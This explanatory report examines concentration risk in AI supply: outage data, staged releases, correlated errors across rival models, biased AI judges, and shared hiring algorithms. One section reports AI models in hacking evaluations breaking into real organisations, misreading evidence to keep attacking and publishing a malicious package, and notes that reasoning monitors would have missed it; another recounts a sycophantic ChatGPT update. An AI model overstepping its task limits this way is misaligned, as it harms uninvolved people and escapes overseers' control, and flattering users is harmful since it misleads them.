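Ookla, which runs the outage-tracking site Downdetector, has tried to measure whether such days are becoming more common. It analysed 3.72 million reports that Americans sent to the site between 1 January 2025 and 16 April 2026, and counted a major disruption on any day when a service received more than ten times its median daily reports for that period. According to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026), ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had six major disruptions between them in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the fourth quarter and 51 in the first quarter of 2026.

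Most of the increase comes from Claude, which accounts for 39 of the 51. Claude received almost no reports in early 2025 and a steady flow only from mid-July, so its median reflects a much smaller service than the one people were using in March 2026. Suppose a service has a median of 100 reports a day, and an hour-long fault leads one user in 2,000 to report it. With a million users, the fault produces 500 reports, five times the median, which is too few for Ookla to count it as a major disruption. With three million users, the same fault produces 1,500 reports and is counted, although the service is no less reliable.

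The other three services had 12 of these days in early 2026, compared with at most six a year earlier. That still suggests a real increase, but the numbers are small. The measure can also make a large service look better than it is. ChatGPT had four of the five biggest days in the data, including one with about 68,000 reports. But it had only two major disruptions in the first quarter of 2026, partly because users file many reports about it even on ordinary days.

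User reports also can't show which part of a service failed, or whether it failed at all. On 3 September, Downdetector recorded a jump in complaints about Gemini. Google confirmed only a limited problem with newly created access keys, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. Some of the complaints may have come from people who had read that AI was down. Ookla's total of 51 doesn't show how often AI services fail together, because it counts each service separately. Two services that fail on the same day add two to the total, just as they would if they failed a month apart.

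In Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026), Ookla's lead analyst, Luke Kehoe, said that businesses using AI take on the risks of both the AI company and the cloud company it runs on. In October 2025, faults at Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, nine days apart, both caused problems for AI users.

### When customers of one supplier move to another

An overload could cause a future outage even if it didn't cause OpenAI's. Suppose three suppliers carry 40, 35 and 25 units of work, and each can take on 20% more. If the smallest fails and its work is split between the other two in proportion to their size, the larger receives about 13 units and the other about 12. Both are overloaded, because they have room for only 8 and 7 more units. If the smaller of the two then fails, the last supplier has 100 units of work but capacity for only 48.

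In general, let f be the failed supplier's share of all the work, m the proportion of its work that moves elsewhere, and s the spare capacity of the remaining suppliers as a fraction of their normal work. They can't carry the extra load if

mf > s(1 − f)

In the example, all the displaced customers move, so m is 1 and the comparison is between 25 and 15. The two remaining suppliers would have enough capacity if no more than 60% of those customers moved, or if their spare capacity were equal to a third of their normal load instead of a fifth. To absorb the loss of the largest supplier, the others would need spare capacity equal to two-thirds of their normal load. Having more suppliers would help, because each failure would displace less work. With 20% spare capacity, an industry of six equal suppliers could just absorb the loss of one.

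Passing this test doesn't guarantee safety. If only 10 of the 25 units moved, total spare capacity would be sufficient, but if all 10 went to the largest supplier, that supplier would be 2 units over capacity. Shared connectors such as MCP's make such an overload more likely because they let many companies switch to the same backup within seconds.

OpenAI had a similar failure inside its own systems on 19 July 2026. According to OpenAI (2026), maintenance at a cloud company made one copy of a database unavailable, and the remaining copies in that region couldn't handle all the requests. As requests slowed or failed, the load on connected services rose. The automatic system for redirecting traffic didn't move enough of it, so other controls began to reject requests to prevent a worse overload. Engineers then redirected traffic to other regions by hand, and service returned within about 20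 minutes. OpenAI could do this because it knew where it had spare capacity, which competing companies don't usually tell each other.

Spare capacity is also expensive. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity it has ordered is available. Keeping a tenth of that capacity idle would cost about $310 million a month. Anthropic warned investors in the same filing that its other facilities might not make up for the loss of a large one, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*.

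### The update that made ChatGPT flatter people

When a supplier's update makes a model's answers worse, the problem is less obvious than an outage because the model keeps answering, and it may take days for anyone to notice.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that, as well as flattering users, the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, which ChatGPT wrote. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

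OpenAI's main change was to add a training reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believed the new signal had weakened an older one that limited flattery. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's first explanation, which was that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The updated model did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it before the full release seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test to measure sycophancy. It went ahead with the release and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial could hardly have caught the problem, because it measured whether people liked the answers, and the flaw was that the answers were too agreeable.

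ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of OpenAI's first post. The update reached at most that many people, because some wouldn't have used ChatGPT during those few days or would have used a different model. Developers whose products called a dated version of GPT-4o kept the old behaviour, so the name "GPT-4o" referred to several different models. Willison (2025) noted that the version in ChatGPT had received five major updates since its launch, and compared OpenAI's second post to a good report on an outage.

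### CrowdStrike and Waymo

OpenAI could withdraw its update without users' help because the model ran on servers it controlled, but CrowdStrike couldn't do that in July 2024. Its program Falcon monitors companies' computers for signs of an attack and regularly receives files that describe new threats. On 19 July, it received a file that it wasn't built to handle. Falcon tried to read data that wasn't there and crashed, and because it runs deep inside Windows, the whole computer crashed too.

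CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers had already been affected. Although this was less than 1% of all Windows machines, the crashes grounded flights and disrupted hospitals because large organisations are the main buyers of this kind of software. Many of the machines crashed again each time they restarted, before they could download a repair, so technicians had to delete the file by hand. Some customers had chosen to run an older version of Falcon, but they weren't protected because that choice applied to the program and not to the threat files, which CrowdStrike sent to everyone at once.

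Waymo's driverless taxis, which all use the same driving system, are a more favourable but mixed example. On 5 November 2026, three of them drove into a construction zone on a California freeway, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that Waymo stopped freeway rides the same day in every market that had them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the California ban didn't apply.

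No authority could do this with human drivers. If many people in five cities had the same bad habit near roadworks, the police would have to find and correct them one at a time. But Waymo could have stopped the rides within hours, and instead it waited five days after the second incident, until the regulator acted. Riders in the other states also lost service because of incidents in California, which was reasonable only because the cars in those states presumably had the same fault.

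The cars had also shared the repair. Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May to improve how its cars handled construction zones and flooded roads, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026). Rides resumed in July, but Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) says the changes apparently didn't solve the problem.

None of this shows that the cars are more dangerous than human drivers. Waymo's own data, cited in Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, show 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death.

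### Releasing updates in stages

The simplest protection against a bad update is to release it to a few users first. If CrowdStrike had sent its file to 1% of its customers' computers and waited an hour, it would probably have noticed that those computers had stopped responding, and most of the 8.5 million machines that crashed would have kept working. CrowdStrike began releasing these files in stages after the outage.

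Staging works best for faults that are obvious and frequent. An update that goes to 1% of 500 million users reaches 5 million people. If each has one conversation and the fault appears in one conversation in 10,000, there will be about 500 cases, which is enough to notice if somebody is looking for that fault. Nobody was looking for flattery in the GPT-4o update, and a longer trial would have collected more thumbs-up ratings and might have made OpenAI more confident in it.

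Staging also delays repairs. When attackers are already using a security flaw, a company that gives the fix to 1% of its customers leaves the other 99% exposed while it waits. CrowdStrike sent out its threat files quickly for this reason. Staging systems can also fail. After its routing mistake on 14 July, OpenAI promised to limit how much traffic a staged release could move at once.

Still, dividing a system into parts and updating them separately often limits the damage. When OpenAI accidentally removed a setting at the start of a routine update, about 35% of ChatGPT requests failed at the worst point, but the groups of servers that the fault hadn't reached kept working normally.

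### Keeping an old version

A company that builds on someone else's model can often ask for a fixed, dated version. It can then test the next version on its own tasks before switching, and an overnight change like the one to GPT-4o won't reach its customers. But it has to repeat those tests for every new version, and until it switches, it goes without the supplier's improvements, including fixes for safety flaws. It also can't keep the version forever, because suppliers withdraw old models.

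A fixed version keeps the weights the same, but the answers also depend on the software and hardware that run the model. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (snowan) summarises Anthropic's report on three bugs that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. The bugs were in the systems that serve Claude, not in the model. One bug sent some requests to the wrong servers, and a later change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased the number affected. Anthropic finished the repairs on 18 September, more than six weeks after the first bug appeared. Choosing a fixed version would not have protected a customer from these bugs.

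Using an older version of a model does not help much in an outage. On 3 September 2026, errors affected Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 as well as the newer Opus 5.

### Paying for a second supplier

After the September outages, an analyst at the research firm Forrester advised companies to use models from more than one supplier. How much this helps depends on whether the suppliers' outages are independent. Suppose two suppliers are each unavailable 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their outages are independent, both will be down at once for about 13 minutes a year. But on the morning of 3 September, Claude was still failing throughout the 34 minutes of OpenAI's routing error, which is more overlap than would be expected from independent outages in two and a half years.

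Duke University's *AI* (2026), a notice from its IT office, recorded problems with both its OpenAI and Claude services that day. Cursor, which offers models from several companies, blamed its disruption on the failures of both Grok and Claude. A second supplier that didn't depend on the same cloud provider would still have helped in most of the other outages described here, including all of OpenAI's in July. Forrester's analyst also recommended that companies find out which infrastructure their suppliers use, but suppliers don't always disclose it.

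Using a second supplier adds work as well as subscription fees. After a Claude outage in June, the software consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) warned that switching automatically between models makes a system more complex, partly because a company has to keep testing its product with each one. It suggested using the same model from a different host instead. Claude, for example, is also available through Amazon and Google. This avoids most of the extra testing and protects against failures in one company's data centres, but any flaw in the model will be present at both hosts.

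A simpler feature may be enough while a product's model is down. Thoughtworks gives the example of a search tool that falls back on ordinary keyword search and tells users that the AI features are temporarily unavailable. The results will be worse, but keyword search can run on the company's own computers and doesn't compete for spare AI capacity.

All these backups work only if the product's software detects that the first model has failed. It can easily detect an error message or a request that takes too long, but a model that has started to flatter people or misread medical questions still answers promptly, so nothing triggers the switch. A company could send every question to two models and compare the answers, at roughly twice the cost, but that would help only if the two models made different mistakes.

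## Whether models from different companies fail independently

One model can check another more reliably when the two rarely miss the same questions and, when they do, rarely give the same wrong answer.

### Agreement among 350 models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer. Most of the data came from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests. Stanford's Helm had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions, and one run by the AI platform Hugging Face had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions.

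Each Helm question has three wrong choices, so two models that picked among them at random would agree on a third of the questions they both got wrong. On average, pairs of models agreed on 60%. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten choices, which lowers the chance rate to about 13%, but pairs agreed on 42% on average. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than chance.

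Kim and colleagues then asked which pairs of models agreed most on their shared errors. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points to a pair's agreement, and sharing a basic architecture added about 8. On Helm, where many of the models are commercial, sharing a developer added only 2 points, while agreement was about 13.5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. A customer choosing two models from Helm would therefore have gained very little by buying from different companies, and the two best models would have agreed more than most pairs.

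Models from different companies sometimes agreed more often when wrong than models from the same company did. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. For a Llama model from Meta and a version of it that can also read images, the figure was 97%. Shared weights would explain the agreement between text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, but Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

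Most of these models were from 2024 or earlier. A more recent test, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), found even closer agreement. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, often because one wrong option was attractive.

### Three forecasters with similar errors

Most of the judgements that people want from AI are very different from multiple-choice tests. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The error was the forecast minus the outcome, with outcomes counted as 1 or 0. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. By the effective-number formula, three forecasters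 with an average correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. All three models also leaned towards expecting events to happen.

The models may have seen some of the outcomes in their training data. To check this, Spiro removed the 27% of questions that all three had answered correctly with extreme confidence, and the average correlation barely changed.

A bigger problem is that this measure would give a high correlation even for forecasters with nothing in common. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening, and two people independently guess 40% or 60% with equal probability. Both guesses will be too low if the event happens and too high if it doesn't. The variance of the outcome is 0.25 and the variance of each guess is 0.01, so the correlation between their errors is 0.25/0.26, or 0.96.

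Unpredictable outcomes can't explain the whole result. The Metaculus community's average squared error on these questions was 0.084, compared with 0.161 to 0.183 for the models, so about half of the models' error was avoidable. By a rough calculation, if the models had shared only the unavoidable half, their errors would have correlated at about 0.5. The rest of the correlation may come from shared bias or shared ignorance, since the models had only each question's title and background, while people could follow the news. Spiro compares the models' figure with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but those come from earlier research, not these 568 questions.

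Spiro also tested whether the models' bias had influenced people. For 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, he checked whether the community's forecasts had moved towards what the models would later say. They had, but they had also moved towards the actual outcomes. Once Spiro allowed for that, the models had no detectable influence, but the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, and probably less likely than most people to copy a chatbot.

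Another comparison looked at errors across five subject areas. People's errors before ChatGPT already followed much the same pattern as the models' (a correlation of 0.87), but the resemblance disappeared afterwards. Five data points are weak evidence, but the result fits Spiro's suggestion that the models learned their biases from people.

### Ten traders worth 1.4

If forecasters' errors are independent, combining many forecasts cancels much of the error. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this works when the forecasters are AI agents. In a simulated market, ten agents running the same small Llama model bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The agents' errors had a correlation of 0.70, which made the ten equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market picked the right answer 67.6%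 of the time, no better than a single agent working alone (70.2%). Raising the number of agents to 40 didn't help.

Begin and colleagues also compared small models from four developers. The correlation between different models was 0.40, so ten such agents would be equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters. That is better than 1.4, but at this correlation, adding more agents could never raise the number above 2.5. The questions came from a test of popular misconceptions, which may have raised all the correlations, since models trained on the same internet text will have been exposed to the same myths.

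Telling agents on one model to play different roles, such as a sceptic or an expert in the subject, lowered their correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 with no clear loss of accuracy. In this test, assigning roles reduced correlation almost as much as using a second supplier. Role prompts may not work as well elsewhere. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared programs written by twelve models and found that the choice of model had the most effect on whether they failed on the same inputs, while the prompting strategy made almost no difference.

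### Why rival models make the same mistakes

The simplest explanation for shared failures is overlapping training data. AI companies all train on large parts of the public internet, so an error that is common online can end up in every model. Similarly, if there is little about a subject online, every model will be weak on it.

Companies also train their models on human preferences in similar ways. People, or a model that stands in for them, compare pairs of answers, and the training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Begin and colleagues isolated this step with the Tulu 3 family of models. The Allen Institute for AI, which developed Tulu 3, published versions from before and after preference training. The training raised the correlation between agents on the same model from 0.56 to 0.80 for the smaller Tulu and from 0.47 to 0.75 for the larger one.

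This is good evidence that preference training makes one model's answers more uniform, but the agents in each comparison were copies of a single model. A model that always gave the same answer would have a correlation of 1 with its own copies even if it had nothing in common with its rivals. Preference training may well push different companies' models towards the same answers too, since people everywhere tend to like confident and helpful replies, but the Tulu experiment didn't test this. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) cites many earlier studies that identify the later stages of training as the main reason models' outputs become less varied.

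Many developers also refine their models using outputs from whichever strong model they can get, as Apple did with Gemini. According to the research that Peter and colleagues review, training on AI-written text makes the loss of variety worse. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) adds that companies measure their models on the same public tests, and concludes that different vendor names are weak evidence of independence.

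Nobody has worked out how much each cause contributes. To do so, researchers would have to train several large models that differ in only one respect, which is very expensive.

### Judges that prefer their own kind

Companies increasingly use one model to judge another's work, because people can't read it all. Models tend to favour their own answers, so a company might choose a judge from a different supplier. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that this isn't enough, because judges also favour other models that resemble them.

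Researchers had nine models judge many other models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions without an answer key. All the models also took the questions as a multiple-choice test, which showed how accurate each one was and how closely its mistakes matched each judge's. Judges tended to give higher scores to models whose mistakes were more like their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice test, with 51% against 41%.

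Accuracy explains part of that correlation. Good models resemble good judges because both are often right, and good models also deserve high scores. When Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell but remained between 0.35 and 0.65 for all nine judges.

Kim and colleagues found the same problem with a different method. They treated a judge's own choices as the answer key, so a model gained credit when it made the same mistake as the judge and lost credit when it was right and the judge was wrong. Every judge therefore overrated models weaker than itself and underrated stronger ones. A company that uses last year's model to grade this year's may underestimate how much the new one has improved. Both groups studied models from 2024 or earlier, but the cause of the bias doesn't depend on the models' age.

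Goel and colleagues also found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. If that continues, AI judges will be least likely to notice the strongest models' errors, which people also find hardest to spot.

### How much agreement to expect

All these findings depend on how "independent" models would have behaved. As Eckhardt and Lee showed for separately written programs, even unrelated systems fail together when some inputs are harder than others. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard, and two unrelated models each get easy questions right 90% of the time and hard ones 50% of the time, so both score 70%. Someone who knows only the scores would expect both to be right on 49% of questions and both to be wrong on 9%, so their results would match on 58%. Their results actually match on 82% of the easy questions (0.9² + 0.1²) and 50% of the hard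 ones, or 66% overall. The variation in difficulty alone accounts for the extra 8 percentage points and gives the models' errors a correlation of 0.19.

Tempting wrong answers have a similar effect on the measure Kim and colleagues used. If a question has three wrong choices, and three-quarters of mistakes go to one of them with the rest split evenly, two unrelated models that both get it wrong will pick the same choice about 59% of the time (0.75² + 2 × 0.125²), which is almost the 60% they found on Helm.

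*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards with a method from educational testing, which estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each item. It treated every answer choice as a separate item to account for tempting wrong answers as well. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. Nikhil Garg also worked on the 2025 study of correlated errors, so he was partly testing his own earlier result.

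The models may still fail together, because the researchers had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the method records those questions as hard. When the researchers analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably have a lot in common, the excess agreement almost vanished, but it came back as they added models from other companies. Similarly, 40 closely related programs that predict people's incomes seemed independent until the researchers added other kinds of program for comparison. Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

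Mistakes in the tests make the problem worse. If 2% of a test's official answers are wrong, two perfect models will both score 98% and agree on every supposed error. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong, and traced some of the closest agreement to flaws in the test. Errors in the answer key make up a larger share of a good model's apparent mistakes, so they may partly explain why agreement rises with accuracy.

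The objection makes no difference to a hospital that has two suppliers and wants to know whether both models will misread the same scan. If both do, the second model gives no protection, whatever the reason. But anyone who wants to reduce the correlation needs to know its cause. If models fail together because they learned the same myth, a model with different training data would help. If they fail together because some questions are hard, it might not, and the money would be better spent on a more accurate model or a human expert.

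### Predicting which models will fail together

A customer choosing a second model would like to know in advance how much it resembles the first. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict this from how models write, using a file compressor of the kind that makes zip files. If two texts share many patterns, compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one alone. Let C(x) be the compressed size of text x, and C(xy) the compressed size of the two texts joined. The distance between them is then

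[C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)] / the larger of C(x) and C(y)

Suppose two texts compress to 40 and 50 kilobytes separately. If they compress to 60 together, their distance is (60 − 40)/50, or 0.4. If they compress to 90 together, combining them saves no space, and the distance is 1. To exclude similarities that come only from using the same characters equally often, Tieman and Markou scrambled each text, measured the distances again, and kept only the part of the original result that the scrambled texts didn't account for.

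They compared 38 models this way on their answers to 100 open-ended prompts, then tested the same models on ten separate benchmarks. Pairs that wrote more differently shared fewer errors on all ten. The average excess of shared errors was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means complete agreement. Differences in the meaning of the answers, the more usual measure, predicted almost nothing on their own.

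The method is promising because it needs no access to a model's weights or training data, but the relationship is weak. After allowing for capability and similarity of meaning, the rank correlation was −0.216, so the measure accounts for about 5% of the remaining differences between pairs. It might help a company drop the most similar pair from a shortlist, but it couldn't show that two models are independent. Even the most different pairs shared more errors than chance would predict. Part of this excess may be due to some questions being harder than others, because Tieman and Markou's baseline allows for tempting wrong answers but not for differences in difficulty.

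### Training models to fail differently

If existing models are too similar, developers could try to train new ones to make different mistakes. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) worked out in *Monoculture Robust Learning* when this is possible with a single set of training data. They studied how to produce several simple programs that answer yes or no, are each accurate, and rarely all fail on the same case.

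Whether programs fail independently depends on why they fail. Training involves random choices, such as the order in which a program sees the examples. Suppose that, on a given set of data, these choices lead one training run in ten to produce a program that misses a certain disease. Five programs trained separately on the same data would then all miss it only once in 100,000 times. Reducing this kind of shared failure takes only more computing time.

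But if the data contain no examples of the disease, every training run will miss it. Suppose it appears in one medical record in 1,000. The chance that 1,000 records include no case is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Cutting that chance to 1% takes about 4,600 records, and each further tenfold cut takes about 2,300 more. Cohen and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, no method can entirely avoid the need for extra data of this kind.

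Researchers have also found that a property called replicability can help prevent shared failures, even though it seems like the opposite of diversity. A training method is replicable if it usually produces exactly the same program from different samples of data, as long as the random choices stay the same. Since the result hardly depends on the sample, most failures must come from the random choices, and training again with new random choices can fix those. The chance that all the programs fail together then falls exponentially with the number of runs.

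Nobody has shown that these theorems apply to large language models. If they roughly do, rival companies that train on much the same public text are like one developer who runs the training several times. Their models will differ where learning depends on chance, but they will all lack whatever the public text leaves out. A model from a supplier with unusual data, such as a hospital network's own records, might therefore protect against shared failures better than another general-purpose model.

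### One testing firm, four AI companies

In 2026, models from four rival companies broke into real organisations' computers during hacking tests built by Irregular, an Israeli testing firm. In such tests, a model has to break into a fictional company's systems and find hidden data. The test computers should have been cut off from the internet, but some weren't.

Anthropic was the first of the four companies to report such a case, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July. Hamit's *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (2026) says that OpenAI disclosed one on 4 August. Meta confirmed another the next day, and in September the press reported that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies in May.

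The shared test setup explains much of why these models failed within a few months of each other, so the timing is poor evidence that the models are alike. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) reports Irregular's statement to CNN that Meta's case was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" as Anthropic's. In tests for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the fictional target also had the same name as a real organisation, and the models attacked the real one. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if Irregular's computers had been properly isolated. Because the cause was shared, Irregular could alert all the companies in late July and correct its setup for everyone.

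The open connection let the models get online, but they behaved differently once there. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but carried on because it assumed the company was part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it. The model kept concluding that the internet was simulated, despite strong evidence that it wasn't. An unreleased Claude model stopped when it realised that its target was real. Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026) reports that Google said Gemini also stopped in each of its three cases, although it had already broken in by then.

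In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. But in September, after examining the records more closely, it concluded that the models had tended to misread evidence in ways that let them continue, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. When its researchers edited the Mythos 5 record to make it clearer that the environment was real, the model usually kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

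This behaviour doesn't depend on Irregular's mistake, because models from at least two companies have entered other people's computers while pursuing a task without Irregular's open connection. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a test. The model went beyond the limits of the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had used a previously unknown software flaw to get out of an isolated test, then entered Hugging Face's systems. A plausible shared cause is training that rewards models for completing tasks, which all these companies use in some form, but Anthropic investigated Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single origin.

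These incidents can't show how closely errors are correlated across companies, because nobody has published how often each company's models met the same trap and left it alone. Measuring that would require running every company's models through the same faulty exercise many times. Anthropic did this with its own models in a simulation. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. Such a large difference within one supplier suggests that customers worried about this behaviour should compare particular models, not just companies.

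Using one AI system to monitor another for such behaviour has the same weakness as using one to grade another. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat its surroundings as simulated.

### What a second supplier buys

Suppose a company asks two models the same 1,000 questions, and each gets 100 wrong. Suppose also that when both are wrong, they give the same answer a third of the time if their errors are independent, and 60% of the time, as on Helm, if their errors are correlated. The table shows the results at three levels of error correlation: none, the 0.40 that Begin and colleagues found between different small models, and the 0.77 average from Spiro's forecasts.

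| Error correlation | Questions both get wrong | Same wrong answer | First model's errors that a comparison reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 | 97 of 100 |
| 0.40 | 46 | 28 | 72 of 100 |
| 0.77 | 79 | 48 | 52 of 100 |

These figures are rough because they combine results from different models and tasks, and the highest correlation is probably an overestimate for the reasons given above. Still, they suggest that a second model reveals between half and three-quarters of the first one's mistakes. That is well worth having when mistakes are serious, but the number that get through is at least about ten times what it would be if the models failed independently.

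Comparing answers also shows only that at least one model is wrong, not which one. At a correlation of 0.40, the two models would disagree on about 126 of the 1,000 questions. Each model would be right on 54 of those, and neither would be right on the remaining 18. The benefit therefore depends on having a person, a document or a calculation that can settle each disagreement.

Letting the models vote avoids that work but wastes much of their diversity. For 98.4% of the questions in the Colombian law test, at least one of 15 models gave the right answer. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, because weaker models that shared a mistake often outvoted the better ones. Similarly, in the study of code from twelve models, no ensemble (a system that combines several models' outputs) beat the best single model, and voting brought less than half the improvement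 it would have if the models had failed independently.

Voting is still better than relying on an average model. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites an experiment in which a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. Voting also protects a company that can't tell in advance which model will be best at its task. If the company can tell, it should usually rely on that model and use another to flag doubtful answers.

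All these measurements concern ordinary mistakes, which models tend to share because the questions are hard or the training data are similar. A second supplier should give good protection against faults specific to one company, much better than it gives against shared mistakes. The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users didn't change Claude or Gemini, and a backdoor in one company's weights won't appear in a rival's unless the rival copied the weights or trained on the same poisoned data.

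## What happens when many employers use one screening algorithm

Employers, not applicants, choose the software that screens job applications, and many employers choose the same vendor. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2023, over 60% of the Fortune 100 used algorithms from one vendor, HireVue. Critics of shared algorithms predict two separate harms. Employers as a whole might hire worse people, and some applicants might face systemic rejection, in which every institution they apply to turns them down.

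### How a better algorithm can lead to worse hires

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that firms can hire worse employees after switching to a more accurate algorithm. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same candidates. Each firm can have its own staff rank the candidates or use a vendor's ranking. The two staffs make independent errors. The vendor's ranking is more accurate, but it is the same for both firms. The firms hire in a random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available.

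Suppose there are three candidates, worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm, and the rankings follow the Mallows model, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. If the factor is 2 for the staff and 2.2 for the algorithm, the staff put the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

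| | Other firm uses its staff | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its staff | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 64.1 | 61.9 |

A firm does better with the algorithm whether or not the other firm uses it. But when both use it, each gets 61.9 on average, slightly less than the 62.1 they would get if both relied on their staff. The algorithm raises the average value of the first hire from 71.4 to 73.9 but lowers that of the second from 52.7 to 50.0. The second hire is worse because the firm choosing second repeats the first firm's ranking mistakes, whereas its own staff would assess the remaining candidates independently.

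According to the theorem, however accurate the staff are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms would adopt even though they would do better without it. This depends on two conditions. First, when two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice in each must be better on average than its second choice, so that an independent ranking helps the firm that hires second. Second, that firm must do better when its competitor uses a less accurate ranking, because this leaves more good candidates available.

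The Mallows model always meets both conditions, but other standard models don't. In the Plackett–Luce model, which builds a ranking by repeatedly picking from the remaining candidates at random, with better candidates more likely to be picked, sharing makes no difference. Kleinberg and Raghavan also found a case with 15 candidates in which the second firm does better by using the same ranking as its competitor than by using an equally accurate independent one. Their model assumes that both firms value each candidate equally and that the staffs' errors are independent. If hiring managers share prejudices, separate rankings help less. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the staff, both firms are better off sharing it.

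The loss can also be tiny, as in the example above, where it is about 0.2%. Kleinberg and Raghavan give one case in which it is about 4%, and another with three firms in which each gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. They can construct much worse cases, but they didn't measure any real employers. The theorem matters mainly because the harm can occur even when the algorithm works as intended and nobody attacks it. No firm would notice the harm by checking its own results.

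### Early tests of shared components

A shared screening algorithm can harm applicants even when firms fill their vacancies with good people, because the same applicants can be rejected everywhere. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that excluding the same people across a whole sector is unfair to them even if the algorithm is accurate overall. Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues built on this argument in *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), comparing a dominant screening algorithm to a bottleneck. They argued that people need several routes to a job, with different ways of assessing them.

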